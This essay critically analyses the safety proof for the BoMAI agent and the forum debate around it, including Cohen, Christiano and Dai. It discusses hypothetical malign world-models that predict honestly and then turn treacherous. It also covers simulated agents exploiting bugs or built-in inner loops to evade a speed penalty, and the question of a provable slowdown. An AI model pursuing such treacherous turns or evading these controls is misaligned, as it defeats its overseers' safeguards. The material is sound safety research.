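(1 − θ) · q · d₁ + θ · (1 − q) · d₂

This is a weighted average of q · d₁ and (1 − q) · d₂, so no choice of θ can bring it below the smaller of the two, g. By the law of large numbers, the average waste per episode eventually settles at or above g. The total lag behind μ\* therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever pattern of guesses the model follows.

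Suppose each wrong guess wastes 100,000 steps. If the operator gets the drug once in a hundred episodes, a model that always guesses he will remember wastes an average of only 1,000 steps per episode. If he gets it half the time, every strategy is wrong half the time and wastes an average of 50,000. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend a probability of one half. The drawback is that the operator forgets half of the episodes and can't tell anyone what he learned in them.

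### One β for every memory-based model

If μ\* needs an allowance of ℓ steps per episode, a memory-based model needs at least ℓ + g. A copy of that model with a smaller allowance eventually uses more steps than its running total allows, however large the slack, and halts. A copy that keeps running has at least g more factors of β in its prior weight than μ\* has. To remove it, the penalty from these extra factors must outweigh any advantage it has in program length.

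There are infinitely many memory-based models, so it isn't obvious that a single β can be small enough for all of them. In 2019, Dai worried that malign models might get more chances to lead as BoMAI goes through more world-models while learning. Cohen pointed to the order of the quantifiers in the theorem. The designer fixes β first, and the same β then works against every memory-based model. If the theorem only provided a suitable β for each model separately, Dai's worry would be justified, because the designer can't know in advance which models will turn up.

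The order is possible because the lag g is the same for all memory-based models, since d₁ and d₂ are, and no rival's program can be shorter than that of μ\* by more than the length of μ\* itself. If μ\* takes 5,000 bits to specify, even a rival that took no bits would be only 5,000 bits shorter. Any β for which β^g is below 2^−5000 is therefore small enough. But μ\* is the fastest model of its kind and may be much longer than the simplest one, so β might have to be very small.

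The last quantity the theorem fixes is the episode after which BoMAI is safe, which depends on what happens to the agent. A copy of a malign model whose computation allowance is too small predicts normally until its steps run out, and until then it may have the highest posterior weight. An earlier result of Hutter's shows that, with probability 1, only finitely many models ever have more posterior weight than μ\*. Each memory-based model among them eventually falls behind for good, so there is a last episode in which any of them has the highest weight.

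### Models that treat new actions differently

A model could also predict every past reward correctly and then output something quite different when the agent tries an unfamiliar action. Cohen and colleagues exclude such models based on how one might describe them in English. They call two functions apparently similar if the same short sentence roughly describes both and contains no control flow, such as "do this until then" or "do this in one case and that in another". For example, "how many people live there" describes one function on cities and another on planets, so these two functions are apparently similar.

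Under the No Grue Assumption, a model that switches between routines that are apparently different in this sense has less prior weight than one that keeps to a single routine. The switch can be between kinds of action as well as between times, so the assumption also applies to models that predict sensibly only for the kinds of action that the agent or its mentor has already taken.

The Real-World Simulation Assumption concerns models that predict accurately for the actions BoMAI and its mentor take. Under this assumption, the only short description of such a model's behaviour on those actions is that it simulates some feature of the real world that has always matched the rewards the operator entered. This covers models that have found a superficial pattern. For example, if the operator had given a reward of 1 to every message containing a table and 0 to every other message, a program could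 predict his rewards perfectly by looking for tables, without modelling him. Cohen and colleagues expect that real rewards won't follow such a simple pattern.

The assumptions combine as follows. Suppose an accurate model is leading. If it treats unfamiliar actions in an apparently similar way to familiar ones, then it simulates a real-world feature for all actions. If it treats them differently, another model with a higher prior weight uses the familiar routine for all actions. That other model has made the same predictions with the same computation, so it also has a higher posterior weight, which contradicts the supposition that the first model is leading. The leading model therefore predicts reward by simulating a real-world feature that has always matched the operator's rewards. The model is benign unless the episode's actions can change this feature through the outside world, in which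 case it is memory-based and the speed penalty eventually removes it.

Malign simulators could escape the No Grue Assumption, because "it outputs whatever the simulated agents decide to write" is a short sentence without control flow that describes both the honest predictions and the betrayal. The proof then depends on the Real-World Simulation Assumption, under which that sentence can't correctly describe accurate predictions. But the reason given for this assumption is that rewards don't follow a very simple pattern, which is no reason to think simulated agents couldn't predict them. People who accept Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior will probably reject the assumption.

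Cohen and colleagues expect some readers to find terms such as "short" and "described by" alarmingly vague. They answer that the argument only requires using the same definitions throughout. They call their assumptions very plausible but not ironclad, and much less dubious than common assumptions in AI papers, such as the assumption that data points are independent. This comparison seems too generous, because researchers can often check independence from the data, but nobody can check which English sentences describe a world-model that no one has seen. Cohen later wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions were obsolete, because the 2020 version of the proof relies on memory instead of time.

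### Calculating a value for β

An appendix to the 2019 paper explains how a designer might choose β. The designer has to estimate how far a memory-based model falls behind in each episode and how much simpler it could be than μ\*. The numbers below are illustrative and far too small for a real simulation of the world.

Suppose it takes a million steps to simulate what happens between episodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest assuming that a clever model can reuse 90 per cent of the work it does after a wrong guess. They consider this very cautious and expect the true figure to be much lower. With an amnesia probability of one half, they multiply the remaining 10 per cent by 1/4, which gives a lag of

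0.1 × 1/4 × 1,000,000 = 25,000 steps per episode

The appendix's factor of 1/4 doesn't agree with the proof. A model guesses wrong half the time whatever its strategy, so the expression for g gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 steps. A model that guesses at random makes each kind of mistake in a quarter of the episodes. The appendix counts only the more frequent kind, while the proof adds both. Using the appendix's 25,000 steps is safe, because a smaller lag requires a smaller β, but it makes the agent learn more slowly than necessary.

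The next quantity to estimate is the difference in program length, measured in machine states. For the simplest machines with two symbols, there are roughly (4S)^(2S) different machines with S states, so specifying one with 100 states takes about 1,730 bits, and one with 150 states about 2,770. If μ\* has 150 states and a malign memory-based model has 100, the malign model is about 1,000 bits simpler. Cohen and colleagues see weak evidence that the malign model is instead the more complex one, since their pseudocode takes nine lines for ν\* and 24 for ν†. But they don't want to depend on this, and advise designers to overestimate both the size of the malign model and the number of extra states that μ\* needs.

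To outweigh an advantage of 1,000 bits, β has to satisfy

β^25,000 < 2^−1,000

β must therefore be below 2^−0.04, or about 0.973. At that value, each step per episode lowers a model's prior weight by 0.04 bits. If simulating the room takes another million steps, the true model takes two million in all, which lowers its prior weight by about 80,000 bits.

| Estimate | Lag per episode | β must be below | Loss for the true model |
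|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25,000 steps | 0.973 | 80,000 bits |
| Factor of 1/2 from the proof | 50,000 steps | 0.986 | 40,000 bits |
| A wrong guess wastes 1% instead of 10% | 2,500 steps | 0.758 | 800,000 bits |
| The malign model is 10,000 bits simpler | 25,000 steps | 0.758 | 800,000 bits |

The true model takes 80 times as many steps as the lag, so it loses 80 bits for each bit by which the malign model is simpler. Even if simulating the room took no computation, it would lose 40 bits for each bit. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates therefore greatly increases the true model's loss.

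### What this does to the bound on exploration

This loss raises Cohen and colleagues' bound on the expected sum of p², where p is the probability that the mentor takes over an episode. In full, the bound is

η · Ent / (w(mentor) · w(environment))

Here Ent is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and the denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. In the example, the speed penalty multiplies the environment's weight by 2^−80,000, which multiplies the bound by 2^80,000, or about 10^24,000. As long as p is 1, each episode adds 1 to the sum, so the proof doesn't rule out a number of mentor episodes with roughly 24,000 digits.

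The real delay could be far shorter. Suppose the true model assigns the events of an episode, on average, twice the probability that a fast, crude rival does. It then gains one bit per episode and makes up 80,000 bits in 80,000 episodes, or about nine years at one episode per hour. The gain might be much greater if each episode contains a lot of text. But no theorem provides such an estimate, because it depends on how well the fast rivals predict.

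A designer can lower the bound by lowering η, but the mentor then takes over less often at first and the agent takes longer to learn. Cohen and colleagues have no principled way to make this trade-off. They also mention setting η so high that the mentor controls every episode until the memory-based models have been ruled out. The value needed depends on the environment, and they made no progress in determining it.

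### A penalty that suits one kind of malign model

An exact simulation of the real world would take far more than two million steps. Dai pointed out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that an ordinary computer takes exponential time to simulate quantum physics, so the true model's prior weight would be too small for BoMAI to reach it in practice. Cohen replied that this makes no difference to the theorems, and that the extra computation would let the designer set β closer to 1. If every step count in the example were a billion times larger, a memory-based model would fall 25 trillion steps behind in each episode. The designer could then use a much milder penalty, and the true model would still lose only 80,000 bits.

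But such a mild penalty has hardly any effect on faster programs. At 4 × 10^−11 bits per step, a malign simulator that predicts with quick approximations and spends a trillion extra steps per episode on its own plans loses only 40 bits. Dai raised this problem in the thread: with β so close to 1, a simulated superintelligence loses almost nothing by being slower than the prediction method it uses, so the comparison between them depends on program length. A designer who calculates β from the lag of ν† therefore can't assume that it will also exclude malign simulators. Excluding them requires a separate estimate, which might call for a much smaller β.

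Cohen's answer, which he labelled "shady", was to replace the exact model with the best approximation to the true probabilities that a program can produce in k steps. He suggested that this approximation could replace the true environment in the proofs if BoMAI considered only models that use at most k steps. BoMAI would become benign much sooner, though it would be less intelligent. It should still be intelligent enough for practical purposes once k was greater than the amount of computation in a human brain. Cohen later added that if β is safe and this reasoning is wrong, BoMAI will be useless rather than dangerous.

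This substitution can fail because two approximations, unlike ν\* and ν†, will usually make different errors. If the malign one is slightly more accurate, a fixed penalty can't permanently offset that advantage.

### The episodes before the agent is safe

The theorem allows any finite number of malign episodes, and one might be enough for a disaster. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai asked how long BoMAI would take to become benign and whether the time was exponential in anything. Cohen referred him to the appendix on choosing parameters and said he hadn't thought the question through very carefully. Dai concluded that people need either a guarantee that covers every episode or a limit on the total harm the agent could do.

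The proof also assumes that nothing has gone badly wrong in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues compare the posterior weights of μ\* and a memory-based model because the two agree "under safe behavior". They might no longer agree if BoMAI had already gotten someone to alter its stored rewards. Christiano said in the thread that asymptotic arguments like this assume the agent gets through enough episodes without a catastrophe. Dai asked whether the paper mentioned this, and Cohen seems to have accepted that it didn't.

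Cohen considered leaving the mentor in charge for a fixed number of episodes at the start. The leading model is certain to be benign once the memory-based models have fallen behind and the leading model has become accurate about the situations that the agent's own behaviour produces. A long enough period with the mentor makes the memory-based models fall behind. But the longer the mentor stays in charge, the later the leading model becomes accurate about those situations, presumably because the agent's behaviour creates situations that the mentor's never did. In Cohen's account, a sufficiently patient designer would get an agent that is benign when it first takes control, might not be benign for a while, and is then benign permanently.

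During the middle period, the leading model could be malign only by being inaccurate. Cohen compared this to a self-driving car, which has to be confused to be dangerous. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that might plausibly lead during that period, but he didn't want to rely on this, because it had taken him months to notice ν†.

Christiano wasn't satisfied, because he thought there were probably many other things like the computer's memory that could mislead the agent, and that the theorem deals with them only because a model that causes trouble eventually loses weight. Cohen replied that no part of the proof relies on the agent trying dangerous actions. Whether the proof succeeds for models other than ν† depends on the No Grue and Real-World Simulation assumptions, which are the hardest assumptions to check.

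An early draft of BoMAI shows how far a theorem about the limit can be from what happens in practice. In that draft, a world-model's prior depended on the length of the shortest program that could write it out, with no penalty for the time that program took. Christiano noticed that such a program could calculate the right predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and replies, and put them in a table. The finished model would be very fast because it would only have to look them up, and the program that wrote it would be only slightly longer than the laws of physics.

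Christiano supposed that an honest simulation takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and that β is below 0.999, so the speed penalty divides its weight by at least e to the power of a trillion. The table would then keep its advantage until N exceeded the largest number that a program of about a trillion bits can print. That number grows faster with program length than any computable function. Until then the speed penalty would have no effect, although Cohen confirmed that the theorem about the limit still held. Cohen awarded Christiano $90 and changed the prior to count the machine's states, as he explains in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. A large table now needs a large machine, which lowers its weight.

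### Whether anyone would still want to use it

Christiano objected in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that by the time BoMAI is provably safe, it may take so much computation that nobody has a reason to run it. In the limit, BoMAI plans with a nearly perfect simulation of the world. Anyone with such a simulation could simulate a human and give them a very long time to think, which seemed to Christiano both safer and more useful. He argued that if an algorithm becomes safe only because it has become hopelessly uncompetitive, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to how a practical version would behave.

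Cohen accepted the principle but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on its becoming uncompetitive. He expected it to start with crude models of the operator and the room, which take much less computation than perfect ones, and to outperform people long before it simulated anyone in detail. People, he reasoned, get by with very rough models of one another. That may be right, but he had only an informal argument that BoMAI would already be benign at that stage. The proof requires the leading model to become accurate, and in the example an exact model first has to make up a deficit of 80,000 bits. So the formal guarantee applies only once BoMAI has moved on to slow models, as Christiano feared.

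Planning also takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each timestep, an agent that compares every plan for an episode of m timesteps has to run its model about 2^m times. Christiano doubted that the result would be more intelligent than a group of 2^m people, since the group could carry out the same search and would probably find a better approach. Cohen replied that a practical version would use a more efficient method, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of promising plans. Someone would then have to check that the approximation didn't make the agent unsafe, for example by giving malign subprograms a new way to influence it.

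Christiano worried most that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a human but may not be good. Someone who relied on it would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can experiment freely with an agent that has no goals outside the room. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can return with a better understanding of the problem, ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that it will fail. Cohen had also considered rewarding the agent according to how well its answer helps the operator make a randomly chosen prediction, which is later checked against outside events. Both methods might well improve the answers, but they require repeated episodes and tests in the outside world, while a less cautious competitor could act on its AI's first answer.

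## Checking the assumption that malign models are slower by a constant factor

BoMAI's theorem requires a memory-based model to fall behind by some fixed number of steps in each episode. Cohen's proposal for making the agent useful sooner needs something stronger. He suggested starting with a low cap on computation and multiplying it by a factor until the agent performs well. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he justified this with an assumption about ratios: on average, a malign model takes at least a constant times as long as the "corresponding" benign model, the one that uses the same simulation of the world. The simulation may be a coarse approximation. With κ for the constant, the assumption is

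average time of the malign model ≥ κ × average time of the corresponding benign model, where κ > 1

The same κ has to hold for every malign model. If the ratios of malign to benign computation time came closer and closer to 1, some malign model might fit under any limit set just above the benign model's time. A κ barely above 1 would also be of little use, because κ restricts how far the designer can raise the limit at each step. Cohen gave no value for κ and said he needed to think more carefully about the proposal.

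### Which benign model is the corresponding one

A malign model can be faster than a benign one. Suppose the constant factor κ is 1.1, and one benign model uses a crude simulation that takes 1,000 steps per episode while another uses a detailed one that takes a million. The malign version of the crude model takes 1,100 steps, which makes it about 900 times faster than the detailed benign model. The assumption only makes sense if each malign model is compared with a benign counterpart that predicts in the same way.

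The counterpart of ν† is ν\*, which runs the same simulation but stops when the operator enters the reward. The counterpart of a malign simulator is whatever prediction method the simulated agents use, run without the agents. In both cases, the counterpart has to be on the agent's list of models and predict at least as well as the malign model. Otherwise, the malign model gains weight with every episode.

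Program length matters too if the designer relies on a speed penalty. Suppose the benign model takes T steps per episode, the malign one takes κT and is d bits shorter, and each step lowers a model's weight by b bits. The benign model has more weight only if

(κ − 1) · T · b > d

The benign model's loss is T · b, so it must exceed d/(κ − 1), however large T is. If the malign model is 1,000 bits shorter, the benign one has to lose more than 1,000 bits when κ is 2, 10,000 when κ is 1.1 and 40,000 when κ is 1.025. A cap between T and κT excludes the malign model whatever its length, but the designer has to set the cap within that range.

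Program length also matters for a mathematical reason. The linear speed-up theorem, a textbook result about Turing machines, implies roughly that a machine can do the same job in a tenth of the steps if it is given more states and more tape symbols, since one new symbol can stand for a block of old ones. If the agent's list included all such machines, the assumption would be true but useless, because every malign model would have a benign counterpart ten times faster and vice versa. BoMAI's machines all have the same fixed set of symbols, which rules out this form of the speed-up. Still, κ means little unless the benign and malign programs are of comparable length.

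### A fixed lag and a fixed ratio

In the earlier calculation of β, a memory-based model took 25,000 more steps per episode than the benign model. If the benign model takes a million steps, the memory-based model is slower by a factor of only 1.025, and this factor shrinks as the benign model takes more steps.

| Benign model, steps per episode | Ratio if the lag is always 25,000 steps | Lag if the ratio is always 1.1 |
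|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.025 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0025 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.000025 | 100,000,000 |

BoMAI's speed penalty depends on the difference between two step counts, so a lag of 25,000 steps is penalized equally in the first and last rows. The effect of a cap that the designer multiplies at each stage depends instead on the ratio of the two counts. BoMAI's theorem could therefore be true even if the assumption about κ is false.

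The lag of ν† might in fact grow with the simulation, because it consists of work on futures that don't happen, and a more detailed simulation puts more work into each future. Let f be the share of the benign model's computation that goes into events between episodes, and r the share of its wrongly guessed work that ν† can reuse. If the operator gets the amnesia drug half the time, then

κ = 1 + ½ · (1 − r) · f

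If ν† can reuse 90 per cent, as Cohen and colleagues cautiously assume, and half of the benign model's computation goes into events between episodes (f = 0.5), then κ is 1.025. This value doesn't change as the simulation becomes more detailed, provided f stays the same. But a crude early model might spend nearly all its computation on the operator and the room. If f is 1 per cent, κ falls to 1.0005.

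A malign simulator's time has two parts. If its prediction method would take T steps when run alone, the whole program takes

v · T + c

Here v is the overhead from running the method on whatever machinery the simulated agents have, and c covers everything else, such as the rest of their world and their plans. The slowdown ratio is v + c/T. If c is a million steps per episode, it adds 1 to the ratio when T is a million but only 0.001 when T is a billion. For detailed models, the ratio therefore depends almost entirely on v, unless the agents' other activities grow in proportion to their predictions. Those activities may not need to grow at all, because agents who have already decided what they want only have to check in each episode whether it is time to act.

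BoMAI's slack, the one-time allowance for starting up, makes c even smaller, because the agents could use it to do much of their planning at the start.

### Why Cohen expects a slowdown

Cohen had told Dai that simulated aliens must be slower than the prediction method they use, because their program runs the method and also has to work out when to betray the agent. This shows only that c is above zero, not that the slowdown is a constant factor. Cohen later added that even checking for the right moment takes time, though in rare cases it may require no extra code. That check adds only a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't establish a constant factor either.

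Cohen bases his argument for a factor on the slowness of general-purpose machinery. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of its rules. To reproduce one step, it has to find the rule for the current state and symbol, carry it out and record the new state, which takes several steps of its own. Simulated agents who can choose any prediction method need such machinery, while a machine built for a single method doesn't. He thinks this follows from a general principle of computation, that the more general a system is, the less well it does any particular task.

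He was 97 per cent confident that running a method on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) makes it at least twice as slow. He was 75 per cent confident that simulating a universe containing life causes an "egregious" slowdown. In the Game of Life, for example, each operation of the inhabitants' computers would consist of many changes to individual cells, and the underlying machine would have to calculate every change.

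The figure of 97 per cent applies only to agents who run their whole prediction method on a virtual machine. A malign model might not do that, so the figure is not the probability that κ is at least 2. The intuition behind Cohen's argument is that treacherous models are very slow in the rare cases where they are shorter. He said in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that this seemed less likely to hold for models nobody had thought of yet.

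He also thought the agents would find it hard to choose a method. One that is too slow gets a larger speed penalty, and one that is too crude loses to more accurate models. They would do best to balance speed and accuracy exactly as the designer's prior does. This may not be very difficult if they know the prior, and the difficulty affects which method they run more than how much slower they run it.

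### Agents who take control of the underlying machine

Paul Christiano didn't accept that general machinery has to be slow. If one universal machine runs all the candidate programs, it is already running the simulated agents, so they could use that machine too. A program could let them write new code for it and hand control to that code. He thought such a program would be barely longer than the original, and suggested, half-jokingly, that it needed only one "use after free" bug in the simulated physics. In this common bug, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which attackers exploit to make the program run their own instructions.

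In his simplest version, the program first simulates the agents, who output a second program, and the machine then runs that program directly. The second program would take no longer to run than an honest simulation of physics, and probably much less time if the agents knew shortcuts that lost little accuracy. The only extra time would be spent simulating the agents at the start, so v would be 1. Christiano agreed that simulating an entire alien civilisation would probably take too long but, like Dai, doubted that this applied to "simpler scientists".

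Dai had been thinking something similar, but Cohen's reply had persuaded him that some machines don't allow it. In the programming language C, for example, no command takes a piece of text and runs it as fast as ordinary C code. Christiano agreed, but added that if someone writes the simulation of physics in C, many possible bugs would let the agents run their own code at full speed anyway.

Cohen answered in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that BoMAI has no common machine for the agents to take over. Each world-model is a separate Turing machine, and nothing that happens in the simulation can change its table of rules. The agents can write a new program on the tape, but their machine has to interpret it step by step. This seems to answer Christiano's objection for BoMAI as Cohen and colleagues define it.

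### A directly coded agent with its inner loops built in

Dai thought that with a fairly severe speed penalty, the leading model wouldn't contain evolved life. It might instead be an artificial general intelligence written directly into the machine's rules, which would remove most of c and every layer of simulated physics. Dai came to accept that such an agent couldn't run newly invented code at full speed, but then suggested two ways it might still beat a straightforward predictor.

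First, the agent's own code could include the most important inner loops of the prediction method, the short pieces of code that run repeatedly. The agent wouldn't have to choose these loops, because the list contains agents with all sorts of built-in loops, and those with useful ones would get the most weight. Second, the agent could keep improving its method until it became more accurate than any fixed one, which might make up for the remaining slowdown.

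Cohen replied to the second suggestion that the whole series of improvements can be treated as one prediction method, and that running this method alone would still be faster than running it inside an agent. Dai objected that the only short program that produces such a series may be the agent itself, trying to work out how to predict a richer world in order to take it over. If he is right, no short program without the agent predicts equally well. A benign program that does so might still exist, but it would be very long because all the improvements would be written into it.

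Cohen thought that built-in loops could reduce the slowdown but not reverse it. He described a scale that starts with a simple universe that evolves life, which has a short description but a lot of overhead. Agents with some subroutines built in are in the middle, and are longer and faster. The program at the other end has all the subroutines built in and is just an accurate predictor with a treacherous turn added, which makes it longer than the accurate predictor alone.

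But Cohen relies on program length at that last point, because the slowdown has nearly disappeared. A program that runs an honest predictor at full speed and checks the date once per episode is only a few steps slower than the predictor. So the assumption can't be true of every malign model. It might be true of those that are at most as long as their benign counterparts, and the No Grue Assumption or a simple preference for short programs would have to deal with the longer ones.

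Christiano replied that building in the innermost part of a single loop saves almost all the computation. Simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the share of the method's running time spent in built-in loops, and let the rest run v times slower. Ignoring c, the ratio is p + (1 − p) · v.

| Share of time in built-in loops | Ratio if other code runs 2 times slower | Ratio if other code runs 10 times slower |
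|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 99.9% | 1.001 | 1.009 |

The agent could be nearly as fast as the honest predictor and also much shorter. Suppose the predictor consists of a 2,000-bit inner loop and 50,000 bits of other code that the agent could work out for itself. If the agent takes 20,000 bits to write down, adding the same loop brings it to 22,000 bits, which is 30,000 fewer than the predictor. If the agent's runtime is 1.009 times the predictor's, the speed penalty outweighs this difference only when the predictor's own penalty is more than about 3.3 million bits.

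Cohen asked for an exact inner loop that would cause this problem, and Christiano moved on to a different question without naming one. Matrix multiplication seems a plausible candidate. Large neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on it, the code can be very short, and the same routine works for networks that do different jobs. An agent with this routine built in could design its own network and run it with little overhead. This makes the middle of Cohen's scale look more dangerous than the two ends he had argued about, though it doesn't prove that such an agent would be shorter than an honest predictor.

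### Replacing a slow model with a fast approximation

Cohen awarded Christiano $35 for objecting that simulated agents can work out a fast approximation from the laws of physics, while an honest program has to contain the approximation.

This doesn't make the malign model faster than its counterpart, because the counterpart uses the same approximation and the agents still have to run it on their own machinery. But the honest program may be far longer than the malign one. If it is a million bits longer, the penalty on it has to exceed a million bits when κ is 2, or ten million when κ is 1.1.

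Cohen answered that honest programs can also use a short description of the approximation. If a slow model takes k steps per episode, one can define a new model as the best approximation to it that takes only log k steps. This definition is only slightly longer than the slow model. Taking the logarithm is a drastic reduction, from 10^15 steps to about 50, but the same kind of definition works for milder ones. The program has to search for the best approximation, but only once. It can shorten the search by stopping at the first approximation that is accurate enough.

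Christiano pointed out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a program that tries every possibility would have almost no weight under a speed penalty. If the approximation takes 10,000 bits to write down, there are about 10^3,010 programs of that length to try. A quicker search needs some cleverness, which could come from an agent with goals, or from a simulated petri dish in which such an agent would eventually evolve and gain influence. He asked for a search procedure that no such agent could beat by being both faster and simpler. Cohen didn't have one, but he expected a powerful heuristic search to qualify because he thought powerful methods tend to be short.

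Even a harmless search wouldn't fully answer Christiano's objection, because a program that finds its approximation while running also has to interpret it. Cohen expects this same overhead to slow the simulated agents down. Cohen's argument requires an honest program that is both short and fast, but writing the approximation into the program's rules makes it long, while searching for the approximation keeps it short but adds the overhead.

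The early draft of BoMAI didn't penalise the time taken to write out a world-model. A short program could therefore have searched for an approximation and written it out as a new machine, which would run at full speed. But simulated agents could also have written out a machine of their own choosing without a time penalty. Cohen put the chance that such agents would dominate the draft at about one in five, and called this very high for practical purposes. Under the later prior, which counts a machine's states, neither the search nor the agents can write out a new machine without a penalty.

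A large slack doesn't help to separate the two either, because a slack that allows an honest program's search may also allow simulated agents to do theirs. Christiano thought Cohen's side had good arguments only for the case where running time counts but not simplicity, because this would rule out reasoning altogether. The more computation physics takes, the more severe the penalty would have to be. He thought a penalty based on circuit size might be severe enough, but considered this an open question.

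### Reusing a simulation of the operator's thoughts

Cohen awarded $20 to David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, for an objection about memory-based models such as ν†. Before typing a reward, the operator may think about what will happen after he leaves. If the agent has proposed an experiment, for instance, he may picture himself trying it in the laboratory. A program that simulates his thoughts to predict the reward will then produce a rough forecast of the outside world. ν† could use this forecast instead of simulating the same events again.

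Krueger himself gave the obvious answer, that a benign model only has to simulate the operator's thoughts and can leave out the actual future. This seemed right to him, but he noted that people will want models that are good but not perfect. An approximate model might do better by simulating the outside world directly than by simulating one person's idea of it. The benign model would then already be simulating events after the episode, and ν† would need little extra computation.

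Cohen said his claim was technically correct for the exact benign model, and agreed that approximate models needed more discussion than the paper gave them. If the operator's forecast is about as accurate as the world-model's, a clever memory-based model could reuse the computation. But Cohen didn't expect the operator to think of everything that matters. To predict how one episode affects the next, a model has to simulate all the relevant outside events, including those that never occur to the operator while he is in the room. Some of the computation used to simulate a wrong future would still be useless.

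This reply supports a lag above zero, but the ratio κ could be barely above 1. If the benign model uses half its computation to model events between episodes, and reuse rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the earlier formula gives a κ of 1.0025. Krueger's objection also applies best to crude models, whose forecasts are no better than the operator's, and a designer who starts with a low cap would be working with such models.

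### Skipping work on unwanted actions

A malign model might even be faster than its counterpart. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described one that simulates every action the human mentor might take and reports the rewards accurately. For other actions it can report any reward, as long as the reward it reports for its highest-rated action is accurate. It can therefore steer BoMAI towards any action that is at least as good as the mentor's best. It saves computation by immediately reporting a reward of zero for any action that doesn't serve its goals, while a model that reports every reward accurately has to work out the true reward.

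Cohen replied that BoMAI counts only the computation for actions it takes. The shortcut saves time on rejected actions, which BoMAI doesn't take, so it doesn't reduce the model's counted computation. If the model chooses which actions to promote by their effects on the outside world, its rewards depend on those effects, and the Useless Computation Assumption applies to the model. If it chooses them on some other basis, it is benign in Cohen's sense. Shah accepted that the harmful versions of his model were memory-based.

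A designer measuring κ therefore has to time each model on the actions that the agent takes. Timing the models on all possible actions could make Shah's model look faster than an honest one. But timing them only on the actions taken leaves out extra work on plans that the agent considers and then rejects.

### How the reference machine decides some cases

Most of the dispute about agents who take control depends on the choice of reference machine, mainly on whether the machine lets agents write new code during the simulation and run it as fast as code that was there from the start.

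| Reference machine | Does newly written code run at full speed? | Ratio for a detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| One that can run any text as code | Yes | Close to 1 |
| C, if the simulation has a bug that agents can exploit | Yes | Close to 1 |
| C, if it has no such bug | No | Above 1, but possibly close to 1 with built-in loops |
| BoMAI's separate Turing machines | No | Above 1, but possibly close to 1 with built-in loops |

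Christiano thought that a good machine for defining a speed prior should run any program without much slowdown, for the same reasons that people want a universal machine. Otherwise the prior might penalise a program just because the machine happens to run that kind of program slowly. Dai asked in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* why anyone should insist on this property if giving it up made BoMAI safer. Christiano agreed that giving it up would be fine in that case.

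A program on an ordinary computer can write new machine instructions and run them at full speed, because programs and data share the same memory. Web browsers routinely do this with downloaded code. An operating system can forbid it, so a designer could copy BoMAI's restriction on real hardware. The protection would then depend on there being no exploitable bugs, which makes it unreliable if the programs may contain agents looking for them.

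The designer also has to decide what counts as one step. If the machine can multiply two large matrices in a single step, every program on it has a fast inner loop built in. Python, for example, usually runs much more slowly than C, but a Python program that spends nearly all its time multiplying large matrices can be almost as fast, because a compiled library does the multiplication. Powerful basic operations would therefore push κ towards 1, even if agents could never run their own code directly. Simpler steps would widen the gap, but they would also make honest programs slower and the designer's calculations less relevant to hardware that anyone would use.

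### What a designer would have to show

To rely on a κ of 1.1 for memory-based models, a designer would need ½ · (1 − r) · f to be at least 0.1. Cohen and colleagues' cautious figure for reuse is too high, because if ν† can reuse 90 per cent of its wrongly guessed work, κ can't exceed 1.05 even if the benign model spends all its time on events between episodes. The designer would have to show that ν† can never reuse more than 80 per cent, or 60 per cent if f is one half.

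For malign simulators, leaving aside the fixed cost c, the requirement is

(1 − p) · (v − 1) ≥ 0.1

If code outside the built-in loops runs twice as slowly, at least 10 per cent of the prediction time has to go into that code. If it runs ten times as slowly, about 1.1 per cent is enough. These conditions have to hold for every prediction method an agent might use, and at every level of detail the cap allows.

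Testing examples can show that a proposed κ is too high, but not that it is safe, because the next malign model might use a better shortcut. The designer needs a lower bound on computation time that covers programs nobody has written, and such bounds are hard to prove even for simple, well-defined problems. The bound would also have to apply to the designer's exact machine and way of counting steps, since a constant factor can disappear when either changes.

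The designer would also have to show that the benign counterparts exist. If Dai is right that an agent may be the only short program that keeps improving its predictions, the benign counterpart could be too long to rank first under a speed penalty. Its length would matter less under a cap on computation time, but only if no malign model with similar accuracy also runs within the cap.

The honest predictor with a date check added is malign but not slow, so nobody could prove that every malign model is slow. A provable version of the assumption would have to be that every malign model is either at least κ times slower than an equally accurate benign model, or longer than a benign model that is as fast and as accurate. An agent with a few well-chosen loops built in might meet neither condition, so the designer would have to rule out that case in particular.

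## Evidence from other settings on whether misbehaviour costs computation time

Paul Christiano asked a simpler version of the same question in *Open question* (2018), before Cohen described BoMAI on the forum. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain an agent with aims of its own. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates.

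Christiano uses "daemon" for an agent that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive, and that may stop predicting well once conditions change. He suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem wouldn't contain a daemon. If a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could have the answer "yes" built in. This circuit would solve the problem equally well, and it would contain no reasoning that could later reach a different answer.

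He couldn't turn this intuition into a proof. The obvious method is to show how to remove the daemon from a circuit that contains one, but the daemon's computation might be impossible to separate from the rest. In the extreme case the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, and no efficient procedure can find the smaller circuit. One commenter replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist. That would be enough for BoMAI too, because its list contains every program that runs within the limit, but not for a neural network, since training may never reach the smaller program.

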